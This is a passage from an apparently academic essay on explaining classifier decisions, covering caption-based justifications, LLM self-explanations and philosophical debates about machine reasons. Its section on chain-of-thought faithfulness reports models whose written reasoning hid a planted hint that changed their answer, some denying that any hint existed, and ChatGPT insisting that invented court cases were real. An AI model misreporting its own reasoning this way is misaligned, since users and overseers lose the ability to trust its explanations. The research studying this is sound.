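*Deep Argumentative Explanations* (2020) criticizes "flat" explanations, which relate the input directly to the output and reveal little about the steps between them. It notes that LIME's scores already resemble weighted evidence for and against a label, and proposes argument graphs to show more of those steps. The added detail can make premise 1 more complete, for example by showing that snow affected the label through a component that also responds to white blankets.

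### Who can use such a reason?

Hornischer and Leitgeb require an interpretation to be in terms that people can understand. Their results meet this requirement only partly, because the proposition a neuron supports is in ordinary language but the neuron itself is not. In Leitgeb's theory, a reason is a fact such as the presence of black clouds, which anyone can check by looking up. A patient who hears that five neurons strongly support melanoma learns only that the classifier leans towards melanoma, which she already knew from the label.

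The method is more useful to the researcher who debugs the network. She can use the strengths to choose which neurons to examine and then find out what they respond to. She only has to run the network and record its activations, without training a second network, and the experiments ran on an ordinary laptop. Hornischer and Leitgeb leave it to future work to extract a simpler network of reasons from the neurons that people could follow.

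Researchers would have to compute strengths for properties such as "the mole has an irregular edge" to give the patient something she could check. They would need photographs in which someone has recorded the edge separately from the diagnosis. If a neuron strongly indicated an irregular edge both among harmless moles and among melanomas, and changing the neuron altered the label, a dermatologist could look at the edge and judge how much it supported the diagnosis. If the strength appeared only when the researchers pooled the two groups, the neuron might be tracking another sign of the disease that usually accompanies an irregular edge.

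## Do written justifications report what produced the label?

Some systems write a sentence beside each label, such as "the mole has an irregular edge". The network that writes this sentence often receives the finished label as one of its inputs, so the sentence may not describe how the classifier reached the label.

### Sentences written to fit a label

In the bird system that Hendricks and colleagues built in 2016, a classifier first names the species. A second network, the writer, then receives the species and the classifier's numbers for the photograph, and produces a sentence one word at a time. The label therefore comes before the sentence, whereas rationale models first select a passage and then classify the text from the selected words.

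Two training signals shape the sentences. To make them relevant to the image, Hendricks and colleagues used five sentences that people had written about each photograph, and trained the writer to predict each word from the photograph, the species and the words before it. To make them relevant to the class, they had the writer produce its own sentence and had another network guess the species from that sentence alone. The reward is the probability that this network gives to the right species. Mentioning a red eye therefore earns more than mentioning black feathers if few species have red eyes. Overall, training minimises

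error in predicting people's words − λ · expected reward,

where λ sets the importance of the reward.

The guessing network identified the species from about 59% of the full system's sentences, but from only 22% of those from a simpler system that saw only the photograph and was trained without that reward. This comparison favours the full system, which was trained to help that network guess correctly. So Hendricks and colleagues also compared each generated sentence with people's sentences about each of the 200 species, and ranked the species by similarity. On average, the correct species ranked about 13th for the full system and 24th for the simpler one.

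They also asked two experienced birdwatchers to rank sentences from five versions of the system as explanations of the species in 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78, where 3 is the average for all five. According to the table of results, second place (2.92) went to a version that received only the species name and so wrote the same sentence for every bird of that species. The experts therefore only slightly preferred sentences that took account of the photograph.

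A sentence written from the species name alone can misdescribe the bird in the picture. The sentence for the downy woodpecker mentioned a red spot on the head, which many of these birds have but one in the test photographs lacked. The full system can make similar mistakes. When Hendricks and colleagues gave it photographs of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole with the label "painted bunting", a colourful species, it described colours that were not in the pictures.

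That last test intervenes on the label and shows that the sentence depends on the label. The label cannot depend on the sentence, because the classifier has finished before the writer starts. To find out whether the label depends on the feature the sentence mentions, researchers would have to blur the eye or the head and run the classifier again.

### An orange beak that was black

If most photographs of a species show some feature, a model that writes justifications can learn to mention that feature whenever it is given that species as the label. *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a pigeon guillemot, a seabird, whose black beak the 2016 system described as orange.

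Their remedy is a *phrase critic*, a network that scores how well a sentence fits the photograph. The writer first produces 100 candidate sentences. A program extracts phrases such as "black beak" from each, and another network looks for the region of the photograph that best matches each phrase. The critic combines the phrases, the regions and the quality of the matches into one score. To train it, the researchers paired true sentences with altered copies, changing "red head" to "black head", for example, and minimised

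max(0, score of false sentence − score of true sentence + 1).

This penalty disappears only when the true sentence scores at least one point higher than the false one. The finished system discards candidates that are poor English and outputs the remaining candidate with the highest score.

On 100 test photographs, 85% of the features mentioned in the chosen sentences fitted the picture, against 79% when the researchers chose sentences for fluency alone. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018), the longer version of the paper, reports a larger test with 2,000 photographs. The critic raised the share of correct phrases only from 76.6% to 78.0%, but it raised the share of sentences with no false phrase from 52.1% to 62.0% (51.5% to 59.7% in the paper's running text). In one failure, the system said that a bird had a red beak when the beak was black and the bird was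 holding a red fruit.

In the four-premise scheme, the critic helps check that the bird has the stated property, which premise 2 requires. The reward for class relevance is a rough substitute for premise 3, because the guessing network has learned which phrases go with which species in the collection. Premise 1 remains unverified, because the critic checks the sentence against the photograph, not the classifier.

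The 2018 system can also write a sentence saying why a bird is not another species. For example, it writes that a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant because it does not have a long flat bill. Hendricks and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, but the system produces it by finding the phrase about cormorants that least matches the auklet's photograph. No one tested whether the classifier would change its label if the auklet had a long flat bill, so the sentence is not evidence of what would have changed the label, though it may be a good argument about the two birds.

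### Pointing at the evidence

People wrote the sentences in the bird collection to describe the birds, not to justify anything. For *Attentive Explanations* (2016), Park, Hendricks and colleagues collected justifications. For photographs of 397 activities, people completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because". For a second collection, people justified answers to questions about photographs. The system treats answering these questions as classification with 3,000 possible answers.

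The system has an answering stage and a writing stage. Each uses an attention map, a set of weights that sets how much each region of the photograph contributes to that stage. The writing stage also receives the answer. Human judges rated its text equal to or better than a person's justification for 33.6% of the questions and 26.4% of the activities. When Park and colleagues trained the same design on ordinary descriptions, the figures fell to 24.0% and 18.0%.

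Some of this success may come from repeating stock sentences. For the questions, 29.7% of the generated texts were exact copies of training sentences, compared with 0.66% for the activities. Park and colleagues suspect that the training sentences for the questions were not varied enough, since each question had only one.

They also asked people to mark the regions that best justified the answer and measured how well each attention map agreed with these marks. In the following table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

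| | Map used to answer | Map used to write the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Activities | 0.04 | 0.37 |

For activities, the stage that wrote the justification concentrated on regions that people would cite, while the stage that chose the label gave most weight to other regions. This is good evidence that the justification and the decision drew on different parts of the picture, but it is not conclusive, because attention weights are an uncertain guide to what produced an output. Grimsley describes an experiment in which Jain and Wallace rearranged the attention weights of a network that rated film reviews, so that "was" appeared important instead of "waste". The network gave the same rating.

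The system's mistakes show how hard it is to infer the cause of an answer from its justification. Asked "Should we stop?" about a photograph of a red traffic light, the system answered "No" and added "Because the light is green". Park and colleagues suggest that it mistook the red light for a green one. That may be right, but the writing stage had received the answer "No" and could have produced the usual reason for not stopping. If researchers changed only the answer to "Yes" and the text then mentioned a red light, the text would depend on the answer and would be weak evidence of how the system had perceived the light. The system also labelled a swimming bear as eating, "Because it is hungry and likes food". A viewer could not check either of those claims in the photograph.

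### Reasons borrowed from players

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) deliberately gave up on reporting the real process. They worked with a program that plays *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. Choosing a move is not quite labelling, but writing a reason for it poses the same problem.

Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, producing 225 pairs of moves and remarks. The researchers turned these remarks into a grammar, a set of rules that produces suitable sentences for any situation in the game. They then trained a network to translate a situation, a move and its result into such a sentence. On new situations, its sentences matched the right rule of the grammar 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always choosing the most common rule would have been right 17% to 20% of the time. These figures measure how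 well the network imitated a grammar based on human players, and don't show how the program chose its moves.

Fifty-three people then watched three robots make identical moves. One came with the generated sentences, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. Participants found the first robot the most satisfying, and one reported being able to get into its mind, although the sentences came from a network that had learned what human players would say.

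The follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), trained the text generator on players' own sentences. The game-playing program used a table that assigns a value to each move in each situation, so a faithful explanation of a move to the right would be that "right" had the highest value. The generated text was instead about avoiding cars. One version of the generator also received the whole board, although the program had learned to play from a limited window around the frog. This generator could therefore mention a truck that the program had no information about. Participants generally preferred detailed sentences, the kind this version was designed to write.

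Grimsley objects that such texts describe how a choice might have been made, when people affected by an important automated decision need to know how it was actually made. He adds that explaining one opaque system with another leaves two systems to explain. He describes the game-playing program as a deep network, which is inconsistent with its use of a table of values, but his objection does not depend on this. The objection is decisive against treating the texts as causal explanations, and Ehsan and colleagues say the texts need not reveal the true decision process.

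The texts can still contain justifications. A clear path ahead is a good reason to move forward, and anyone can check on the screen whether the path is clear. The first-person form is the problem, since "I moved because the path was clear" presents a normative reason as if it were the program's motivating reason.

### When the classifier writes its own reasons

A large language model can output both the label and the reasons for it, without a separate model to write them. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that this does not make the reasons more faithful. A model produces an explanation as it produces an answer, by predicting one word after another. It has no record of the weights and activations that produced the answer, so Sarkar concludes that the explanation cannot reflect them. He mentions that ChatGPT gave lawyers court cases that did not exist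 and, when they asked, told them the cases were real.

A model's written explanation can be accurate even though, as Sarkar rightly says, asking for one does not start an inspection of the network. If training has made a model give weight to age when it labels patients for heart disease, the same training may also have made it likely to write that age matters. We therefore need experiments to find out whether the model's explanations match the causes of its labels.

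*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment. The researchers added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer, and compared the models' answers with and without it. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the suggestion shifted the answers significantly, but the models' written reasoning did not mention it. Later researchers found the same problem in models trained to reason at length before answering. Some of these models wrote that they saw no hint in a question, although a hint in it had changed their answer.

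*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A text can report some real causes and omit another. But if the answer would have been different without the hint, the reasons in the text were not enough to produce it, and a reader who thinks they are complete will be misled about premise 1.

Other tests work without planted hints. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the actual effect of each concept in a question on the model's answer with how often the model's explanations imply that it had an effect. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the model labels a text and then has to edit it as little as possible to change its own label. Researchers can then run the model on the edited text. If the label changes, something in the edit made the difference, whatever reasons the model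 gives.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that existing tests suit language models. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. Asking for an explanation can also affect the answer. A convincing test therefore has to repeat each comparison and keep the request for an explanation the same in both conditions.

### Predicting the next label

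Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. They asked 18 language models to make yes-or-no classifications, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. For each case, they found another in the same data that differed in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted the original model's label for the second case, with and without seeing its explanation of its label for the first.

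The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or about 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer improved predictions less, even when that model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The result at least suggests that these explanations are not generic arguments that any model could have written for the same label.

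In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong even though they had the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 was given a scenario in which a car will kill four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. The model chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle may be a good reason for the first choice, but it cannot be what determined both.

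However, this kind of bias was not the main source of misleading explanations. When the models predicted people's incomes, a change in education raised the risk of a misleading explanation by about 40%, while changes in sex or race made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant features.

A high score on this test can go with a bad reason. Take the original wolf classifier and the photograph of a wolf in snow, and ask an observer to predict the label for the other three combinations of snow and snout. An observer who knows about wolves but has no explanation will go by the snout and get one of the three right. With the explanation "because of the snow", she gets all three right, so the score is

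(1 − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 100%.

When the justification is "because of the snout", she still gets only one right, and the score is 0%, although a snout is excellent evidence of a wolf everywhere. The snow gets full marks on the same test, even though snow in the mountain valley is no evidence of a wolf.

### Training models to disclose causes

Researchers have also tried to train models to write more faithful explanations. One obstacle is the lack of faithful explanations to train on. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses constructed examples for three text classification tasks, and describes them only as more likely to count as faithful than the explanations the models wrote on their own.

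Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, avoid the need for examples by rewarding a model according to its own behaviour. They illustrate this with a question about whether Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report in order to be helpful or to take credit. If the model answers "to be helpful" but switches to "to take credit" when the researchers insert the word "secretly", a faithful explanation should mention that word. The model earns a reward for mentioning an insertion that changed its answer, or for leaving out one that did not.

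The correlation between influence and mention is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when the model mentions exactly the insertions that changed its answer. In two small models, training raised it from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a set of questions not used in training. If half the insertions changed the answer, and the model left out an insertion that did as often as it mentioned one that didn't, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that influence and mention agreed in about 83% of cases.

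Cheah and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of training, in which models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. These models became about as good at this as the others were at disclosure, yet they still rarely mentioned the insertion when asked to explain their answers.

Disclosure also transferred poorly between kinds of influence. After training only on random words, one model became slightly better at disclosing the effect of a user's stated opinion, but the other did not. Neither model became better at disclosing the effect of random words after training only on stated opinions. A developer who has trained a model to disclose the effect of inserted words therefore can't assume that it will disclose which features of a patient's record decided a diagnosis.

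*Self-Interpretability* (2025) comes closer to that case. It reports that language models can accurately state how much weight they have learned to give to different attributes in a decision. Further training made these reports more accurate, and the improvement partly carried over to other decisions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) has a more ambitious goal: to train models to describe their internal representations and mechanisms. Its main hypothesis is that a model can learn to describe its own internals better than another model could. Like Chalmers's reason logs, even perfect reports of this kind would supply only premise 1.

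### Using a text that may be unfaithful

Suppose that a system labels a photograph "melanoma" and adds "because the mole has an irregular edge", but the classifier responded to a pen mark on the skin. A dermatologist looks at the mole and sees that its edge is irregular. This gives her some reason to accept the diagnosis, and the pen mark does not weaken that reason. The label therefore has some propositional justification, which she could have found without the classifier. It lacks the analogue of doxastic justification, since the edge did not cause the classifier to output it.

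She would be wrong to count the text as a second piece of evidence, on the assumption that the classifier had based its label on a suspicious edge. She would also be wrong to use the text to predict the label on the next mole, which might have a smooth edge and a pen mark. A patient who relied on the text to contest the label would look for the mistake in the wrong place.

A convincing text should not reassure her either. By the odds rule, it raises the odds that a label is right only if right labels get convincing texts more often than wrong ones do. A text generator that is given the label may produce almost as convincing a text for a wrong label. For example, when Park and colleagues' system mislabelled manual labour as power yoga, it wrote that the man was sitting on a yoga mat. A viewer can discover the mistake only by checking the image, where the supposed mat appears to be a rug.

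A text written to fit one label is also likely to leave out evidence against it, which leaves premise 4 unsettled. Sarkar proposes that a language model asked to explain itself should first state that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer. For the mole, the dermatologist would also get the best case for "harmless" and could check both sets of arguments against the skin. To find out whether the classifier relied on the edge, someone has to smooth the edge in the photograph, leave the pen mark in place, and rerun the classifier.

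## Does a classifier have reasons of its own?

If a dermatologist calls a mole a melanoma because its edge is irregular, the irregular edge is her motivating reason, because she took it to count in favour of the diagnosis. The same explanation of a classifier's label may mean only that a smooth edge would have changed the label. Philosophers disagree about whether classifiers can have motivating reasons too. If they can, people might assess a label as they assess a doctor's decision, by asking for the reasons behind it and judging whether they are good ones.

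*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks which kind of human reason should be the model for explanations of AI. Othello's belief that Desdemona was unfaithful explains why he kills her, but his motivating reason is the supposed infidelity itself. In a classifier, an active component might correspond to the belief and the irregular edge to the infidelity. The dispute is about whether a classifier can take the edge to favour a label the way Othello takes the infidelity to favour killing her.

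### The intentional stance

Zerilli defends explaining classifiers as if they had beliefs and desires. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we use our knowledge of what the parts are for, as when we predict a chainsaw's behaviour from a diagram. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and expect it to act sensibly given its beliefs and desires.

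Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Predicting its next move by calculating the flow of electrons through its circuits would take enormous effort. It is far easier to assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, rank its 20 or 30 available moves, and expect one of the best four or so. On Dennett's view, anything we can usefully predict in this way counts as having beliefs and desires. Zerilli claims that something in a machine can play the same role in our predictions as beliefs and desires do, not that machines literally have them.

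He applies this to a network that gives prisoners risk scores when they come up for parole. Its "beliefs" include the data about the prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training. One of these might be that prisoners are high risk if they are over 21 and their offence rates above 8 on a scale of 10. Others might concern good behaviour and the number of past offences. Anyone who knew these rules could predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence rated 7 would get the label "low risk". But the rules conflict for an 18-year-old first offender who has behaved badly, so predicting the label would also require knowing how much each rule counts.

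The network's "desire" is to assign risk scores. Zerilli concedes that this is trivial, but thinks it is still useful. We can't predict what a parole officer will do from his beliefs about reoffending alone, because he might secretly stand to gain from a prisoner's release. A classifier has no such ulterior motives, so we can assume that it will act on its "beliefs".

### When is such an explanation enough?

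Zerilli first argues for parity between explanations of human and machine decisions. Institutions use classifiers in positions that people used to hold, and people in those positions explain their decisions by citing beliefs and aims. A council that bans tall buildings could scan its members' brains before the vote, but saying that it believes the ban will protect the area's recreational facilities would be more useful. Zerilli argues that if this explanation is enough to assess the council's decision, a similar one should normally be enough to assess a machine's. Brains and deep networks also both involve so many interacting processes that a full account of either would be unintelligible. He treats parity as a presumption that other considerations can outweigh.

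His second argument, which does not depend on the comparison with people, is that an explanation with two features is often enough for assessing a decision. The first feature is intentional structure, which keeps the explanation short and meaningful. The second is that the explanation tracks the system's behaviour, so that people can predict its outputs much better than chance, even for new inputs. Prediction tests the explanation because factors that really produced a decision should produce it again in the same circumstances. Prediction alone is not enough, since someone could predict every output by running a copy of the system without understanding any of them.

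Zerilli does not say that such an explanation justifies the decision. A good decision also has to be reasonable by the standards of some field, such as chess, sentencing or lending, and the explanation helps only someone who knows those standards. If an explanation showed that a risk tool linked high criminality to Hispanic heritage and to a sibling's conviction for union picketing, a lawyer could use that to challenge a score, but would have to supply the relevant law. In the four-premise scheme, the reader has to add premise 3 to the explanation, which provides only premise 1. Similarly, *Artificial intelligence explainability* holds that explanation methods describe how a model works but don't give good reasons for the outcome.

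Zerilli also allows exceptions. People need a deeper account of the system if the explanation doesn't predict its outputs reliably, or if they have to repair a malfunction. They may also need one if the system is so simple that it hardly makes decisions. When a label rests on a correlation that nobody can explain, even a detailed account of the system may not be enough to assess the label.

### A good prediction from the wrong feature

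An explanation can meet both of Zerilli's conditions and still cite the wrong feature. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes a tool for predicting reoffending that relies on ethnicity, while the system that explains it cites age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool labels all 50 members of one ethnic group "high risk" and all 50 members of another "low risk". In the first group 40 people are under 25, and in the second only 10 are. The explanation "high risk because under 25" then predicts the label correctly for

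(40 + 40) ÷ 100 = 80%

of them, where guessing would be right half the time. It is also easy to state as a belief, namely that people under 25 are likely to reoffend. A judge who considers youth an acceptable sign of risk might approve of it. Yet if researchers changed a person's recorded age and left the ethnicity alone, the label would never change. Premise 1 is false for age, so the judge has approved of a feature that the tool does not use.

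Zerilli could require a higher standard of prediction. He asks only that explanations of classifiers predict at least as well as officials' explanations of their own decisions, and he admits that nobody may be able to measure how well officials' explanations predict. But he also says that the cited factors must actually have influenced the decision. To enforce that, he would have to test the predictions on cases where age and ethnicity don't vary together, which means intervening on one while holding the other fixed.

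It is also unclear what the language of belief adds. Zerilli concedes that explanations without it may work just as well if they are short and predictive. "The label changes if the snow is removed" is as short as "the classifier believes that snow indicates a wolf", and at least as useful for predicting labels. So by his account, people can assess a label without treating the classifier as an agent.

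### Reasons for the person who decides

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, have a different motive for attributing reasons to machines. They want someone to be responsible for decisions that rely on machines. In their example, a hiring system rejects April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender. If the process is fully automatic, there may be nobody to blame, because the developers may have been unable to foresee the rejection. Baum and colleagues therefore want a personnel manager, Herbert, to make the final decision.

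Herbert's involvement is not enough to make him directly responsible for discriminating against April, because people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. If he follows an accredited system and has no access to the grounds of its recommendation, he knows that he is rejecting her but can't know that he is discriminating against her.

The problem is worse when Herbert and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert ranks April among the top three applicants because of her experience, her grades at Yale, a foreign language and her time abroad, but the system does not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so any choice he makes is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that without explanations the system is pointless when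 it agrees with him and undermines his responsibility when it doesn't. The claim about agreement is too strong, because agreement from a reliable system would give Herbert some reason to be more confident. Baum and colleagues also consider whether past accuracy could settle the disagreements. They reply that Herbert and the system may have equally good records, and that in hiring it is hard to establish who chose well.

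Baum and colleagues think Herbert needs an explanation that shows which information the recommendation was based on, whether each item counted for or against April, and how strongly. He can then find out whether he and the system disagree about the facts or about what the facts support. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system no longer counts the degree in April's favour, and also treats the bribe as a reason against hiring her. Herbert, whom they describe as a man of low moral character, also discounts the degree but thinks a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company.

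Baum and colleagues argue that a counterfactual explanation would be less helpful here. Herbert can't tell from "Without the bribe, the system would have recommended April" whether the bribe cancelled the value of the degree or counted against her directly. But a second counterfactual can separate the two roles. Suppose the degree is worth 2 points and the system recommends anyone with at least 1. Whether the bribe cancels the degree or subtracts 2 points, April scores 0 with the bribe and 2 without it. If she instead had the bribe and work experience worth 2 points, but no degree, she would score 2 and be recommended if the bribe only cancels degrees, but would still score 0 if it subtracts 2 points.

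Herbert can therefore learn what role the bribe played from facts about what the recommendation depends on. Baum and colleagues come close to this view, because they use "motivating reason" in what they call a functional sense. Information is a system's reason if it plays a suitable part in determining the output, even if the system isn't aware of anything. They accept that a network may contain no decision process in the relevant sense, or one too complicated for people to understand. In either case, they would build a simpler model that behaves similarly in similar cases, as LIME does, and attribute reasons to that model.

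An explanation can settle a disagreement only if people are willing to change their minds, and the participants who judged hotel reviews usually were not. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that only the final decision has to be explainable. Herbert could meet this requirement by giving his own reasons for hiring or rejecting April, even if an opaque system helped him in some more limited way. Nobody would then have to attribute reasons to the system.

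### Does assessing a label require a motive?

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues. He divides theories of reason explanations into two families and holds that neither fits black-box models.

On causal or dispositional theories, an explanation by reasons cites states that cause or dispose an agent to act. But a motivating reason also involves a normative attitude, since the agent takes something to count in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude. In the invented wolf classifier, for example, snow adds 3 to the score. This helps determine the label, but nothing in the formula corresponds to regarding snow as good evidence of a wolf.

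According to interpretative theories, explaining a decision by reasons presents it in a favourable light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Graff argues that anyone who gives such an explanation should be able to answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. A dermatologist can say why an irregular edge matters to her, and we can understand her concern to catch cancer early. When a heatmap highlights the same edge, there may be no further answer to why it mattered from the classifier's point of view. Graff concludes that causal explanations are a better model for methods such as heatmaps, and that talk of reasons could raise false expectations and lead people to rely too much on the system.

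Part of this dispute is about the word "reason". Zerilli attributes only analogues of beliefs to networks, and Baum and colleagues have already dropped the awareness requirement, so they could accept much of what Graff says about networks. Graff's warning about expectations is harder for them to answer. Someone who hears that a classifier "had a reason" may assume that it could defend the reason or would give it up if the reason proved bad. Baum and colleagues could avoid this risk by calling the items on Herbert's list "factors", and Herbert would lose no information.

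We can therefore assess a label even if the classifier has no motivating reasons. Premise 1 is only that the label depended on a feature, and the other premises are about the thing classified. Babic and colleagues object that current explanation methods cannot supply motivating reasons, but a dermatologist who knows that the label depended on the edge can judge how well the edge supports the label without knowing any motives. Motives matter more when we judge people, since a parole officer who releases a prisoner for a bribe has done wrong even if the prisoner was harmless.

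*Making AI Intelligible* raises the different condition that an output must mean something, such as that Lucie is high risk, before there is anything to justify. When an official repeats the label, the official's statement meets this condition even if the classifier's output means nothing.

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* questions whether a reason the decision-maker gives is better than one other people find. It acknowledges a tradition in political thought that requires decision-makers to state their own reasons to be accountable. But some injustices result from habits and social norms that the individuals involved don't know about, so others have to discover the explanation. A factual label is an easier case, since an irregular edge is equally good evidence of melanoma whoever points it out.

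### Keeping to one's reasons

Peters argues against the assumption that people are as opaque as machines. Its defenders often cite an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly handed them the picture they had rejected. Most did not notice and gave sincere reasons for a choice they had not made. The philosopher Cameron Buckner concludes that people, like explanation systems, have to infer the grounds of their decisions.

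Peters emphasizes that when the participants later chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In a study by Strandberg and colleagues, people rated political statements and then received false feedback that reversed their answers. Many accepted the reversed opinion and often still held it a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

He takes this as evidence that giving a reason is partly a commitment. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she then treats inexperience as irrelevant, so she tends to make her later decisions consistent with the reason she gave. That reason may then influence her later decisions even if it did not influence the first one.

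Explanation systems have no such effect on the classifiers they explain. The tool that relies on ethnicity will not start relying on age because an explanation mentioned age. Peters doubts that developers would want it to, because if a simple explanation could determine the outputs, they would not need the complex network and would lose whatever accuracy its complexity brings. He fears that people will trust these explanations too much, since they are used to getting reasons from people who try to act on the reasons they give.

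The fear is reasonable, but the commitment changes little about the decision being assessed. As Peters says, people cannot change the past causes of their decisions. If the recruiter rejected the first applicant for his accent, that remains the cause even if she judges everyone by experience afterwards. Her consistency makes her easier to rely on in future cases, and it would do so even if she kept to a bad reason.

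The evidence is also weaker for reasons than for choices. The participants who stuck with a face may not have done so because of the reason they gave. Peters's evidence about reasons is that people rarely accuse each other of inconsistency, but they may not check very often. He acknowledges that he knows of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

Peters limits his comparison to one person and one automated system, and sets aside combinations of the two. In practice, a developer who has claimed that her tool ignores ethnicity can retrain it until the claim is true. The developer, rather than the tool itself, then regulates the tool by the reasons she has given.

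### Public reasons in science

Developers are central to Peters's later exchange with the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen. Koskinen argues that scientists can rationally trust a colleague's classifications only if someone can explain the criteria behind them on request. In passages that Peters (2024) quotes in *Living with Uncertainty*, she denies that explanation methods meet this need. She argues that when an opaque network has classified a large set of data, these methods do not let researchers check whether its decisions are morally and socially acceptable, so they do not provide what she calls justificatory reasons.

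Peters replies with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to amyloid plaques in a particular region and cites her training on thousands of scans and her past accuracy. No one, including her, can be sure that these plaques alone determined her judgement. If her colleagues may still accept her reasons, he argues, they may accept similar ones from a system that highlights the plaques and comes with details of its training and accuracy. If we demanded a complete account of what caused a judgement, we would have to distrust every human scientist as well.

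This is a good argument against demanding a complete account. But the neuroradiologist's reasons would support the diagnosis regardless of what led her to it. Her colleagues can see the plaques for themselves, they know from medical research that plaques go with Alzheimer's, and the remaining support comes from a track record. The example therefore shows that public justification does not require premise 1, and it does not settle whether a highlighted region produced a network's label. Koskinen also has a point about large data sets, where nobody inspects each case. A team of human classifiers can publish written criteria that others can apply to the same cases, whereas a network usually comes without them.

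Peters lists several ways to find out whether highlighted features made a difference. The most direct are interventions, such as masking a feature. He also suggests comparing different explanation methods, but this gives weaker evidence because the methods may share a fault. Finally, he suggests comparing explanations of different models trained on the same data, but two such models may rely on different features, so their explanations can differ without either being wrong.

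Besides accuracy, he wants experts to validate the system, scientists to help design it, and developers to monitor it and make its explanations sufficiently faithful. Developers can measure how much each feature influences the labels, remove or change some features, retrain the classifier and measure again. He therefore holds them responsible for how the classifier works, even though they cannot follow every step. Some uncertainty will remain, but he points out that this is true of all empirical science and suggests that trust should come in degrees.

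This position is in some tension with his earlier paper, which gave people's reasons an advantage over a machine's. The two positions are consistent, since he claimed only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent. But by his earlier argument, the neuroradiologist commits herself to looking for plaques in the next scan, and a heatmap involves no such commitment.

### Systems that answer questions

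LIME produces a list of scores and cannot respond if someone asks why a feature should matter, but language models can. Baum and colleagues would welcome explanations that respond to questions, because the most relevant reasons depend on what the listener already knows and wants to find out. They suggest giving the most important reasons first and the rest on request.

Graff requires accurate answers about the decision-maker, so the ability to answer is not enough by itself, and a language model's account of its own grounds may be unfaithful.

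Conversation matters more to Peters's argument, which is about explanation systems separate from the classifier. If a language model labels a series of applicants in one conversation, it computes each label from the text so far, including any reasons it has already given, so a stated reason could influence the next label. Researchers could test this by asking for a reason after the first applicant in half of the conversations, then checking whether later labels follow that reason more closely than in the other half. Even if the labels did, the effect might disappear in a new conversation, whereas a recruiter can remember what she said last month.

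Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, takes a stricter standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom. On this standard, people who give a reason take on commitments. They can lose their entitlement to those commitments if the commitments conflict, and they are bound by how they then repair or withdraw what they said. Muhammad examines one short answer from the language model Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. One answer is not enough to show whether a model keeps its commitments. To test this, someone would have to point out a conflict, let the model revise its reason, and see whether its later answers fit the revision.

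A model that fails this test may still produce a useful answer. If a dermatologist asks why an irregular edge matters, the answer might be that melanomas have irregular edges more often than harmless moles do. A heatmap cannot provide this premise, which links the edge to the diagnosis. The dermatologist can check the premise in the medical literature whether or not the model relied on it.
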